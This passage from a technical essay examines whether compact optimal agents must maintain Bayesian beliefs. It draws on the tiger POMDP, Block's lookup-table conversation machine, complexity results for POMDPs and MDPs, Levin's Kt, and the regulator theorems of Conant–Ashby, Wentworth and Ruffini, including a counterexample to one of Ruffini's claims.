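The three rows don't describe exactly the same behaviour. The controller is optimal for the endless, discounted problem, but in a run of fixed length it opens doors slightly too readily near the end. With a surplus of two and two steps left, opening a door and then listening is worth about 5.7, while listening once more before deciding is worth about 6.6. An optimal policy for a fixed run would need an extra clause for the last few steps.

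The 31 bits also depend on the format. Lusena and colleagues use a table that gives an action and a new memory state for each pair of an observation and a memory state. In this format, the tiger rule uses four memory states, one for each surplus of −1, 0 and +1 and one for having just opened a door, and takes about 29 bits.

No general Bayesian program comes close to 31 bits in any ordinary language. Even if the language had a built-in solver, the program would have to state all 18 numbers of the model in less than two bits each. A filter written specially for the tiger problem can be much shorter. It can store the odds that the tiger is on the left, multiply or divide them by 17/3 after each noise, and open a door when they pass 9 or fall below 1/9. The counter does the same thing with smaller numbers, adding or subtracting 1 and comparing the result with 2. It is shorter than the filter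 only because its constants have fewer digits, but that is enough to make the fourth premise fail for this problem if "filter" means a program that stores probabilities and multiplies them.

If we instead count anything that meets all four senses of computing beliefs as a belief filter, the controller qualifies, but only for histories that its own actions can produce. Suppose someone jams the doors when the surplus reaches two, so the agent has to listen again and hears another noise from the same side. The correct belief rises to 0.995, but the controller has no node for that belief and returns to the middle node, which stands for 0.5.

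The match also depends on the symmetry of the problem. If a tiger on the left gives a correct noise 85% of the time and a tiger on the right only 80%, one noise from each side leaves the belief at 0.44 instead of 0.5. The five-node controller would treat these two beliefs alike and fail sense 1, even though listening is the right choice at both. A general filter would need only one number changed, and that advantage could matter more if the agent had to handle many such problems.

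### Block's conversation machine

Philosophers of mind had already argued about giant tables and compact programs when discussing the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. After each remark from the judge, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. In a second version, the conversations form a tree with one prepared reply to each possible remark. This tree is a history table in the sense used here. Block used the machine to argue that a capacity for sensible conversation is not enough for intelligence. In his view, the machine has that capacity but has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance.

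Block anticipated the objection from size. He assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. A tree needs to branch only on the judge's fifty sentences, but that still leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰ histories. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowed longer and freer remarks and estimated that the judge could type more than 10³⁶⁷ different things at a single turn. Block's answer to the size objection was that the machine only has to be logically possible, even if it could never be built. That may be a good defence of an argument against a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't help predict what design, training or evolution will produce.

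Size matters much more in Shieber's (2006) *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, which proposes that an agent is intelligent if it can converse sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A table that fits into a given number of bits can cover only a conversation whose information content is roughly the logarithm of that number. Shieber takes 10¹²⁰ bits as an upper bound on the information capacity of the universe and rounds it up to 10²⁰⁰. A table of that size could cover only about 670 bits of conversation, or 140 words of English, which people speak in less than a minute.

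A machine might still pass if it had stored only the conversations used in the test. Shieber therefore proposes choosing the tests at random. If a machine replies sensibly in more than three quarters of 1,000 random tests, the probability that it could do so in fewer than half of all possible conversations is about 1 in 10²⁷.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, refines the limit. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every cube one Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres) on a side, could support 36.6 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times older, it could support only 37.2 seconds. But signals also have to cross the store in time for the machine to answer, which cuts the limit to about 27 seconds and means it no longer depends on the universe's age. Physicists' tighter bounds on storage, which depend on surface area instead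 of volume, lower it to about 18 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in each cubic centimetre could support less than six seconds of conversation.

These calculations settle the matter for complete tables of conversation, but their implications for the remaining programs are less clear. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes how critics of John Searle used the same contrast. Searle had argued that a program could pass the Turing Test without understanding anything, and the critics replied that he was tacitly picturing something like a giant table. They said that to explain how a compact program could pass, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. This is very close to the argument from compactness to belief. Aaronson finds it extremely interesting but declines to endorse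 its conclusion about minds. He also thinks that even if the table were close to the best possible program, we would have little hope of proving it with current mathematics. The fourth premise needs a proof of the same general kind, a lower bound that covers every program other than the filter.

Shieber's limit also applies to storage, not to description length. McDermott points out that an automatic procedure could generate Block's table from an intelligent program by working out every reply in advance. The table would be far too large to store, but its Kolmogorov complexity would exceed the program's by only a few bits, as with the table-builder in the tiger problem. McDermott concludes that if the original program has mental states, we can't simply assume that the table lacks them.

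A wide range of partly compressed designs also lies between the complete table and a program that reasons about the world. McDermott's example is a judge who says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat the name. A complete table needs a separate branch for every name, but a program that copies the name into a storage slot can use one branch for all of them. Block suggested combining a fairly small number of trees with such tricks. McDermott doubts that a few tricks would make much difference to the size of the tree, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have a nearly exhaustive program that works. But his doubts concern open-ended conversation, and in the tiger problem one small trick, keeping a running count, replaces the entire table.

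Block describes another kind of compact program, one that imitates a person by calculating the paths of all the particles in the person's body. Running it for a year instead of an hour means solving the same equations more times, with no exponential growth. In his opinion, this machine would not be intelligent either. Whether or not he is right, knowing that a program doesn't use a table isn't enough to know what it calculates instead.

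## Description length when running time is limited

For the tiger problem, the model with a general solver takes about 2,300 bits, almost regardless of how many steps the task has. But with three actions and two observations at each step, a 20-step task makes the solver call itself more than 6²⁰ times, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. At a billion calls a second, it would need over six weeks to choose its first action. A history table for the same task takes up about 200 kilobytes and gives the answer at once. Kolmogorov complexity, K, does not include running time, which matters for an agent that has to act in time.

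One extra line of code solves the problem by storing each result under the current belief and the number of steps left. The solver can then reuse that result whenever another history leads to the same belief. The belief in the tiger problem depends only on the surplus of noises from one side, so there are at most 400 results to store. Storing results under whole histories would save no time, because the solver reaches each history only once. A time limit can therefore favour beliefs by itself, provided that many histories share them.

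### What preparation cannot achieve

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that preparation, such as storing results, most likely cannot make every POMDP manageable. Suppose someone studies a POMDP for as long as they like and then gives the agent notes. The notes may contain anything, such as a compressed table or the weights of a trained network, but their length must be at most polynomial in the size of the POMDP's full list of probabilities and rewards. The agent must then find an optimal action at each step in polynomial time. No such scheme works for every POMDP unless the complexity classes PSPACE and Σ₂ᵖ are equal.

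The two classes differ in how often "there is" and "for every" may alternate. A problem in NP is to decide whether there is a short string that passes a quick test. A problem in Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, is to decide whether there is a short string x such that, for every short string y, the pair passes a quick test. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, has no fixed limit on the number of alternations.

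A game illustrates the idea of the proof. Take a logical formula made of clauses, such as "x or y" and "not x or not y". One clause is picked secretly and uniformly at random. The variables are then set to true or false in a fixed order, some by the agent and the rest by flips of a fair coin that the agent can see. The agent earns 1 if the secret clause is true. Since it never learns which clause that is, it can be certain of the reward only if it makes every clause true however the coin lands.

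With the two clauses above, the order matters. If the coin sets x first, the agent gives y the opposite value and always wins. If the agent sets y first, the coin makes one clause false half the time, and the agent wins with probability 3/4. In general, the agent can guarantee a win exactly when a statement of the form "there is a value of the first variable such that, for every value of the second, there is a value of the third…" is true. Deciding whether such statements are true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

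The game is a small POMDP, because its state only has to record the secret clause, the current variable, the last toss and whether the secret clause is true yet. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, there are at most 160,000 states. If short notes and a fast way of using them always existed, the long statement would be true exactly when there are notes such that, for every sequence of tosses, an agent that follows them makes all the clauses true. This condition contains only one "there is" and one "for every", followed by a quick test, so every problem in PSPACE would belong to Σ₂ᵖ.

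If the formula has a short description, the optimal policy in this game has low K, because a program made of the model and the solver can generate it. The full history table is fast to use. But if PSPACE and Σ₂ᵖ differ, some games of this kind have no program for the optimal policy that is both fast and reasonably short.

By early December 2026, nobody had proved that PSPACE and Σ₂ᵖ differ. Even P ≠ NP was still open, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), expected no quick answer from AI. A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself separate PSPACE from Σ₂ᵖ. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had disproved a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies relied. It held that some problems can be solved only by trying nearly every possible answer.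 Disproving it does not make those problems solvable in polynomial time, so it does not refute the theorem's assumption. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% because of the disproof, then raised it to 96% when AI systems proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture.

### Updating a belief and choosing an action

In the formula game, the belief is easy to maintain. The tosses carry no information about the secret clause, so all the clauses remain equally probable, and the agent only has to tick off those that have become true. With 400 clauses, the belief fits into 400 yes-or-no entries. The hard part is deciding how to set the next variable. If a short, fast rule could turn the ticks into an optimal action, the ticks and the rule together would be a short, fast policy, which the theorem rules out.

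The same division between updating beliefs and choosing actions holds for any POMDP whose states and probabilities are all listed explicitly. With a thousand states, one belief update takes about a million multiplications, however long the task is, but choosing an optimal action may require comparing plans for all the remaining steps. An agent with too little time to plan optimally can therefore still maintain an exact belief and choose actions by a cruder rule.

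Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe several such rules. One treats the most probable state as if it were certain, another picks the action that yields the most information, and others take a vote among several rules. They are often very easy to program, but they can perform badly. In the tiger problem, the first rule opens a door too early, after a single noise. More generally, unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a policy within a fixed fraction of the optimum for every POMDP.

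A belief filter can thus run within a time limit that is too short for a planner. But the limit gives the filter no advantage over a finite-state controller, which runs even faster.

Updating also takes little time only relative to the full list of states. A world with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, even if its rules fit on a page. Suppose its hidden state is a random setting of 30 variables, and the agent observes whether that setting makes some formula true. If it does, the denominator in Bayes' rule is the fraction of settings that make the formula true, and in general every known way to find that fraction exactly amounts to counting those settings. In worlds of this kind, a time limit may rule out the exact filter as well as the planner.

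### Good policies can be long even when nothing is hidden

Large worlds with short descriptions are a problem for policies too, even if the agent can see the entire state. In Liberatore's *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011), networks of logic gates, called circuits, describe the dynamics, the rewards and the policy. A circuit's size limits the length of its description, and also limits how much it computes because each gate operates once.

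Liberatore's process first spells out a random formula with n variables. The agent must then declare it satisfiable, meaning that some setting of the variables makes it true, or unsatisfiable, meaning that none does. The process then draws a setting at random. "Unsatisfiable" always earns 2. "Satisfiable" earns 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the random setting makes the formula true, and 1 otherwise. If no setting works, "satisfiable" therefore earns 1. If just one of the 2ⁿ settings works, the chance of earning 2ⁿ⁺¹ adds 2 to the expected reward, bringing it to almost 3. The optimal policy therefore always declares correctly whether the formula is satisfiable.

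One such process covers every formula with n variables, so a small circuit for its optimal policy would recognise all the satisfiable ones. If every process of this kind had a small circuit, NP would be in P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a separate circuit for each input length. As Liberatore notes, the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. The assumption that NP lies outside P/poly is also unproved, since a proof would show that P ≠ NP.

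A short program can still compute the optimal policy by trying all 2ⁿ settings. Liberatore also warns against inferring length from difficulty. For example, it may be impossible to work out whether a given program ever halts, but the answer takes only one bit. He therefore needed a separate proof for his result.

For some processes, settling for a good policy instead of the best one does not avoid the problem, as Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) showed in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*. In their construction, each bit of the next state depends on only a few bits of the present one, and the reward is a linear function of the state. The process represents a conversation between Arthur, who has limited computing power and can toss coins, and Merlin, who has unlimited computing power and wants to convince Arthur of a claim.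 The state is the content of Arthur's memory. The agent plays Merlin, and it receives the reward if Arthur accepts the claim.

For every problem in PSPACE, there is a conversation of this kind in which Merlin can convince Arthur of true claims but almost never of false ones. If a small circuit could play Merlin even moderately well, small circuits could solve every problem in PSPACE by simulating the conversation many times and checking whether Arthur ever accepted. If small circuits can't solve every problem in PSPACE, then for any two polynomials p and q there are infinitely many processes in the family where no circuit of size p(n) achieves more than 1/q(n) of the optimum.

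Even when a small policy would perform well enough, selection may not find it. According to Mundhenk's *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, limiting a policy's size makes finding the best one easier in theory, moving the problem from PSPACE-complete to NP^PP-complete. A searcher can guess a small policy and then evaluate it by summing over all possible runs, but no known method does either step efficiently in general.

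### Models, policies and values

Other results compare the sizes of circuits for the model, the optimal policy and the optimal value function, which gives the best total reward still achievable. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, study circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows, which roughly correspond to neural networks with a fixed number of layers.

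In their simplest example, the state is a string of n bits, each action flips two of them, and the reward comes when all are 0. A shallow circuit of modest size can compute the effect of any action. But the agent can reach the reward only if the number of 1s is even, so any circuit that computes the value function must also determine whether that number is even or odd. A 1984 theorem shows, without relying on any unproved assumption, that no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can do this.

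The optimal policy in this example is simple, however. The agent flips the two leftmost 1s until none are left, and a shallow circuit can find them. An agent can therefore act perfectly without being able to calculate how well it will do. The value is hard to compute only for shallow circuits, because a program that reads the bits one at a time can track whether the number of 1s is odd or even with a single bit of memory.

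Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that real networks with a few layers can represent both sides of Zhu and colleagues' separation. They construct processes with wider gaps. In one, the agent sees a formula and can either give up immediately for a reward of 0.5 or set the variables one by one and receive 1 if the formula comes out true. A shallow circuit can represent the model, but finding the optimal first action is NP-complete. In another, the agent sees a diagram of logic gates and chooses which to evaluate next, with a reward if the final output is 1. Evaluating any gate whose inputs are known is a good policy and easy to compute. But the value depends on the final output, and finding that is P-complete, so parallel computation probably cannot speed it up much.

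Feng and Zhong suggest that models are the easiest to represent, policies are harder and values are the hardest. They expect the gap between models and policies to be wider in POMDPs, where a policy may depend on the whole history. Their examples establish this order only for the processes they built, and it fails in the tiger problem, where the five-state controller is shorter than the model. Where the order does hold, storing a model saves space, but relying on one under a deadline works poorly because the agent needs time to compute an action from it.

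### Charging for time

Leonid Levin proposed a measure, now called Kt, that counts length and time together:

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t(p) over all programs p that print x.

Here |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it runs. Doubling the running time carries the same penalty as adding one bit to the program. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior uses a similar penalty to define a probability distribution. In a simple version, each program has a weight of 2^(−|p|)/t(p), so the weight halves when the program becomes one bit longer or takes twice as long to run. Applying this to a policy also requires deciding whether t covers a single decision or the agent's whole life, including any preparation. The following example counts a single decision.

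Suppose an adviser hears five binary reports about a hidden binary state that may change between reports. The adviser then picks one of two opening moves in a game, and a colleague plays the next 30 moves. The programming language has built-in commands for solving POMDPs, updating beliefs and reading lists, and the model takes 20 bits to describe. With two actions and two observations per move, an exhaustive planner must examine 4³⁰ = 2⁶⁰ continuations.

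The adviser could instead store one bit for each of the 32 possible sequences of reports. If the right choice changes at a single value of the belief, a third program can update the belief and compare it with a stored threshold. Suppose the part of the model that concerns the reports takes 14 bits and the threshold takes 10.

| Program | Length in bits | log₂ of running time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
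| Belief filter with planner | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| List of 32 answers | 32 | 5 | 37 |
| Belief filter with stored threshold | 24 | 7 | 31 |

The filter with a planner is the shortest program, but when running time is counted, its total is 43 bits more than the list's. The filter with a stored threshold then has the lowest total, because it stores only the result of the slow planning and computes the belief each time it runs. With three reports instead of five, the list would need only eight bits and would have a lower total than either filter, whether or not running time is counted.

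Kt also penalizes slow programs very little. In the 20-step tiger problem, the solver's 6²⁰ calls add only about 52 bits to its Kt, which remains far below the table's. Each further step adds fewer than three bits to the solver's Kt and doubles the size of the table. A logarithmic penalty therefore changes the ranking only when the table stores few answers. A fixed deadline is much stricter, since an agent that has to act within a second can't use a program that runs for six weeks, however short its code is.

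### Worst cases and typical ones

The theorems about POMDPs and about succinctly described worlds concern worst cases. They imply that some processes have no policy that is good, fast and compact, but they don't show that such processes are common. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk expect fast algorithms to come close to the optimum on many POMDPs, and they mention a well-known maze that needs just one bit of memory. The theorems also describe how policy size grows as problems get larger, so they set no minimum length for the policy in any particular task, such as a formula game with ten variables, which is easy.

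Difficult states need not be rare within a hard process. Allender and colleagues note that, under the same assumption, they can choose the process so that every small policy does very badly on a non-negligible fraction of states. But they designed that process to encode a hard problem.

Zhu and colleagues come closer to typical cases by extending their example to a large family of processes in which actions take effect only when some condition holds. If the condition is drawn at random from a certain class, the value function is almost always too complex for shallow circuits of polynomial size to compute, while the model remains simple. They also trained small networks on data from five simulated robots. The networks' errors were consistently larger for the optimal value than for the next state or the reward. These experiments did not compare models with policies, which matters more for an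 agent that only has to act.

Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a randomly chosen process would usually show the same separation. The answer would depend heavily on how the process was chosen. If someone drew every transition probability independently, the model would have no short description, and a belief filter would lose much of its advantage in length. The environments that animals and robots face are more regular than that, and nobody designed them to encode logic problems. If an agent already acts well under a deadline, its task has at least one good, fast policy. The worst-case theorems don't establish how short such a policy could be for that task, or whether the shortest one would maintain a belief.

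## Theorems that derive a model from minimal memory or compression

The fourth premise, that nothing shorter than the belief filter performs as well, is hard to prove because it covers every possible program. A few theorems avoid this difficulty by using a measure of size that is easier to analyse, such as the amount of information an agent stores. They show that the smallest successful agent by that measure contains a model of its surroundings.

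### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved the oldest of these theorems. In their setting, a system is in a random state s, a regulator that sees s responds with r, and s and r together determine an outcome z. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. (Entropy is the average number of bits it takes to record which outcome occurred. It is zero if the outcome never varies.)

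Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and these lead to different outcomes. Always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less evenly spread, which lowers their entropy. An optimal regulator minimises this entropy, so it randomises only between responses that lead to the same outcome. Removing that randomness doesn't change the outcomes, and it leaves a regulator whose response is a function of the state, r = h(s). Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator, and they count it as a model of the system because h maps the system's states to the regulator's responses.

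*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) proves much less than its title suggests. Under its definitions, any rule without needless randomness counts as simple, even a table with a million entries, and any function counts as a model. If one response produces the same outcome in every state, a regulator that always gives that response is optimal. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) argues that it makes little sense to call such a regulator a model of anything.

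Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that a regulator that sees the state can simply pass on its input unchanged. His first repair is to let the regulator see only data x, which may leave s uncertain, and to have it maximise expected utility. After x, the best action a is the one with the highest value of

Σₛ p(s | x) u(s, a).

This sum depends on the data only through the posterior p(s | x). Two sets of data with the same posterior therefore give the agent the same decision problem, and an agent that doesn't vary its behavior needlessly responds to both in the same way. It behaves exactly like an agent that computes the posterior and then discards the data.

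*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends this result to regulators that minimise entropy. This case is harder because the best response to one set of data can depend on the responses to others. In the proof, the entropy of a mixture of two outcome distributions is at least the average of their entropies, so randomising between two responses never gives lower entropy than the better of the two. According to the post, theorems of this kind concern only a regulator's inputs and outputs. A history table could therefore satisfy them as well as a filter could.

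### Memory between the data and the game

Wentworth's main theorem does constrain what happens inside the agent, because it adds a memory with a cost. Events happen in this order:

1. Data x arrive, with probabilities that depend on a hidden state s.
2. The agent stores a summary m of the data and loses the data themselves.
3. A second piece of information, y, arrives and selects which "game" the agent plays. It may depend on s, but given s it does not depend on x.
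4. The agent chooses an action a using only m and y, and receives the utility u(s, a, y).

For data x and game y, the best action is the one with the highest value of

Σₛ p(s | x) p(y | s) u(s, a, y).

A strategy lists an action for every possible y. We assume for now that there is always exactly one best action, so each x has exactly one optimal strategy.

The data x appear in the sum only through the posterior p(s | x), so if x and x′ have the same posterior, then in any given game the same action is best after either one.

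**Different posteriors require different strategies if the games are rich enough.** Wentworth calls a set of games sufficiently rich if, whenever x and x′ have different posteriors, the best action differs in at least one game. If the agent gave x and x′ the same summary, it would act the same way after both in that game, and that action would be wrong for at least one of them. An optimal agent therefore gives them different summaries.

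The summary m of an optimal agent therefore determines the posterior, so m has at least as much entropy as the posterior. An agent that stores only the posterior reaches this minimum. In any other optimal agent that reaches it, summaries correspond one to one with posteriors. This theorem describes a quantity that the agent stores, whereas the theorem of Virgo and colleagues only permits an observer to attribute beliefs to the agent.

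In statistics, this m is the minimal sufficient statistic of the data about the hidden state. James, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2017), in *Trimming the Independent Fat*, define it as the lowest-entropy function of the data that keeps all the information in the data about another variable. To construct it, one groups all data values that give the same conditional distribution over that variable. The result is unique except for the labels on the groups. If the data are the whole past of a process and the other variable is its whole future, the groups are the process's causal states, the smallest memory that predicts the future as well as the whole past does.

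### One game and several games

A variant of the tiger problem shows how much depends on the games. The tiger stays behind one door, and the agent hears three noises, each from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Someone then offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the tiger is on the left. The agent should buy it whenever its belief in "left" exceeds the price. The eight possible sequences of noises lead to only four beliefs, one for each possible number of noises from the left.

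| Surplus | Probability of this surplus | Belief in "left" | Price 0.05 | Price 0.5 | Price 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.309 | 0.995 | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| +1 | 0.191 | 0.85 | Buy | Buy | Decline |
| −1 | 0.191 | 0.15 | Buy | Decline | Decline |
| −3 | 0.309 | 0.005 | Decline | Decline | Decline |

If the price is always 0.5, the agent only has to remember which side produced more noises. That takes one bit, whereas the belief has an entropy of 1.96 bits and the full sequence 2.57 bits. If the price can also be 0.05 or 0.95, each belief has a different strategy, so m must take four values, one for each belief.

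Longer data demand more prices. Twenty noises lead to 21 possible beliefs, and since n prices divide the beliefs into at most n + 1 ranges, it takes at least 20 prices to separate them all. But one game can be enough if its actions are fine-grained. Suppose the agent names a number r and pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if the tiger is on the left and r² if it is on the right. With belief b, the expected penalty is

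b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r²,

which is lowest at exactly r = b. This single game meets the richness condition by itself. What the condition really demands is that every difference between beliefs affects some decision, however many games that takes.

In the original tiger problem, later noises serve as y. The agent should listen at surpluses of −1, 0 and +1, so its next action doesn't distinguish these three beliefs, but its actions after further noises do. Another noise from the left makes opening a door the best choice at +1 but not at 0, and another noise from the right does so at −1 but not at 0. An optimal agent for the endless problem therefore needs a different memory state for each of the five beliefs it can reach, and the counter has five states. The theorem's conclusion is true of the counter, but it holds however the memory states are labelled, so it gives no reason to prefer stored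 probabilities to a tally.

### How much the assumptions matter

Exact optimality matters a great deal. Suppose the three ticket prices are equally likely. An agent that stores the belief earns 0.232 per offer on average, one that stores only the majority side earns 0.223, and one with no memory earns 0.150. Cutting the memory from 1.96 bits to one therefore costs about 4% of the earnings. If selection tolerates a loss of that size in return for less memory, it will favour the single bit over the belief. (Theorems that allow some regret exist, but they rely on a wide range of environments or tasks.)

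Wentworth says that the conclusion about equal posteriors holds even without a unique best action, because an agent that minimises stored information will pick the same strategy for equal posteriors whenever several are optimal. But ties also affect the richness condition. With ties, the agent has to keep two beliefs separate only if they have no best action in common in some game. Otherwise it can merge them, sometimes in more than one way. For example, after two noises the possible beliefs are 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97. If the price is always 0.5, buying and declining are equally good at the middle belief, so the agent can group it with either neighbour. Both groupings are optimal and take equally little memory.

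The theorem also applies at only one point in time, between the data and the game. It does not limit how the agent gets from x to m, which could be by a Bayesian calculation or a stored list of summaries. It applies again after every observation if the remaining games are rich enough each time and the agent carries forward only its minimal memory. Each memory state then corresponds to a belief, and the next memory state must correspond to the updated belief. But the correspondence can differ at every step, and decoding the belief from memory may take a lot of computation.

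Finally, the theorem minimises stored information, not program length, and the two criteria can favour different designs. Suppose the tiger has a 10% chance of switching doors between noises. Recent noises are then better evidence than old ones, and each of the eight possible sequences of three noises leads to a different belief. If the games are rich enough, no optimal memory therefore has less entropy than a plain log of the noises. The recorder, which keeps such a log and repeats its whole calculation at every step, is as good as a filter by this measure. It may also have a shorter program than an agent that finds a more convenient encoding.

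At the cut, the theorem establishes the first two of the four senses of computing a belief, namely that one can recover the belief from m and that m holds nothing else. It also establishes part of the fourth. The data can influence the action only through m, so replacing m with the summary for another posterior makes the agent play the strategy that suits that posterior. But senses 3 and 4 also require a decoder that does a fixed amount of work, which the theorem does not guarantee. It establishes sense 3's update rule only with the further assumptions about repeated cuts.

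*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* criticises the whole approach as a simple corollary of facts about minimal sufficient statistics. According to the post, an agent with one fixed utility function only needs to predict how much utility its options will bring, so model-free reinforcement learning, which learns the value of actions without learning how the environment works, doesn't contradict these theorems. A comment under the post, evidently by Wentworth, "at least somewhat" endorses this view, even of his own version. The criticism seems fair, because the richness condition comes close to assuming that every detail of the belief matters, which makes it unsurprising that an optimal agent has to remember every detail. The theorem is still useful for showing when a limit on memory favours beliefs, but whether a real task meets the richness condition has to be established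 separately.

### Ruffini's algorithmic regulator

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, uses Kolmogorov complexity directly. The world W and the regulator R are deterministic programs that exchange signals for N steps, during which the world prints a string of N bits. Let a be the complexity of this string when the regulator is on, and b its complexity when a null regulator sends only zeros. (All complexities here take N as given.) The regulator is good if

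Δ = b − a

is positive, so that regulation makes the world's output simpler. A thermostat that turns an erratic temperature record into a regular cycle would qualify.

A regulator contains a model, in Ruffini's sense, if it shares algorithmic information with the world:

M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R).

K(W, R) is the length of the shortest program that produces both W and R, so M is the number of bits saved by describing them together instead of separately. M is about zero if they have nothing in common, and about 1,000 if both contain the same random 1,000-bit string.

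The theorem concerns someone who sees the output and asks which pair of programs produced it. Before seeing anything, this observer gives each program of length L a weight of 2^(−L). Ruffini then proves that the posterior weight of any particular pair is at most

C · 2^M · 2^(−Δ),

where C is a constant. The proof has four steps.

1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of a program that prints the output is its prior weight divided by the total prior weight of all programs that print it. A standard result, the coding theorem, puts this total within a constant factor of 2^(−a). The posterior weight of the pair is therefore at most a constant times 2^(a − K(W, R)).
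2. By the definition of M, K(W, R) = K(W) + K(R) − M.
3. With the regulator off, the world's program generates a string of complexity b with only constant help. So K(W) is at least b minus a constant.
4. Substituting these into the exponent gives at most M − Δ − K(R) plus a constant. Since K(R) isn't negative, dropping it can only loosen the bound.

This proof is sound, but it concerns one pair at a time. Ruffini also claims that the total posterior weight of all pairs with M at or below Δ − k is at most a constant times 2^(−k). A large Δ would then make it almost certain that the regulator shares nearly Δ bits or more with the world. The claim about the total does not follow from the proof, because many pairs with tiny weights can have a large total weight.

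A counterexample shows that the claim is false. Suppose that for every string y of N bits there is a world that prints y when the regulator sends zeros and prints only zeros when the regulator sends ones. Suppose also that the regulator always sends ones. Its program is a few bits long, so it can share only a few bits of information with any world. Most strings y are incompressible, so b is about N. With this regulator the world prints only zeros, so a is close to zero and Δ is about N. Each pair of world and regulator has a description of about N + c bits, for some constant c, and hence a weight of about 2^(−N−c), in line with Ruffini's bound. But there are 2^N such pairs, so their total weight is about 2^(−c) however large N is, whereas the claim implies that it should shrink roughly as 2^(−N).

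The claim still fails if the evidence includes the exact value of b, because the total weight of all the pairs with that b is at most a constant times the weight of the worlds of this type with the same b. For example, someone can make a room much quieter by closing a window without knowing anything about the traffic outside.

Ruffini describes a similar world in an appendix, to show that the output can be simple when M is close to zero. That world falls silent after a run of zeros from the regulator. The null regulator also sends zeros, so turning the regulator off makes no difference and Δ is zero. Changing the signal from zeros to ones is enough to make Δ large. Ruffini offers the probabilistic analysis in answer to such cases, but these cases keep a fixed share of the weight under the paper's own prior.

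The error is easier to see for a fixed world and regulators of a fixed length. Each extra shared bit doubles the weight of a pair but roughly halves the number of regulators that share that much with the world, so the two effects cancel. The appendix makes the same mistake about long programs in general. It claims that programs k bits longer than the shortest one have a total posterior weight of at most a constant times 2^(−k). But there may be about 2^k such programs for the same output, each with about 2^(−k) times the weight of the shortest, so the proof bounds their total only by a constant. The journal version of *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026) repeats both claims.

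The argument still supports comparing individual pairs of world and regulator. If two pairs explain the output equally well, and their worlds and regulators have the same lengths when described separately, the pair whose world and regulator share more information has the greater weight. But Ruffini's practical test only compares the compressed length of a system's output with the regulator on and off. It can't show how much information the regulator shares with the world, since a regulator that merely closes the window would easily pass.

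The internal model principle, a theorem from control theory that Ruffini discusses for comparison, does place a model inside the controller. In its classical form, it says that a linear controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances, even when the controlled system changes slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a constant disturbance, for example, a controller needs an integrator, which adds up past errors. An ordinary on/off thermostat has no integrator, and the temperature keeps cycling. However, the theorem assumes perfect control, not small size, and the integrator's running sum of errors is not a probability distribution.

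Even if M is large, the regulator need not have beliefs. Suppose the world compares a random string z with the regulator's signal, printing 0 where the two match and 1 where they differ. A regulator that stores a copy of z and outputs it makes the world print only zeros. Both Δ and M are then about N, the highest values possible here up to a constant. Yet this regulator ignores everything it could observe. M depends only on the two programs, so it stays the same throughout the run, whereas a belief changes as evidence arrives.

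## The effect of a wider range of environments and tasks

In the tiger problem, the five-state controller takes 31 bits and the general Bayesian program about 2,300, so a preference for short programs favours the controller. The same preference may favour the Bayesian program when an agent must handle many problems, since each problem might need its own controller while one general program could handle them all. This depends on how the problems vary and how much the agent learns about the variation in advance.

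### Two kinds of breadth

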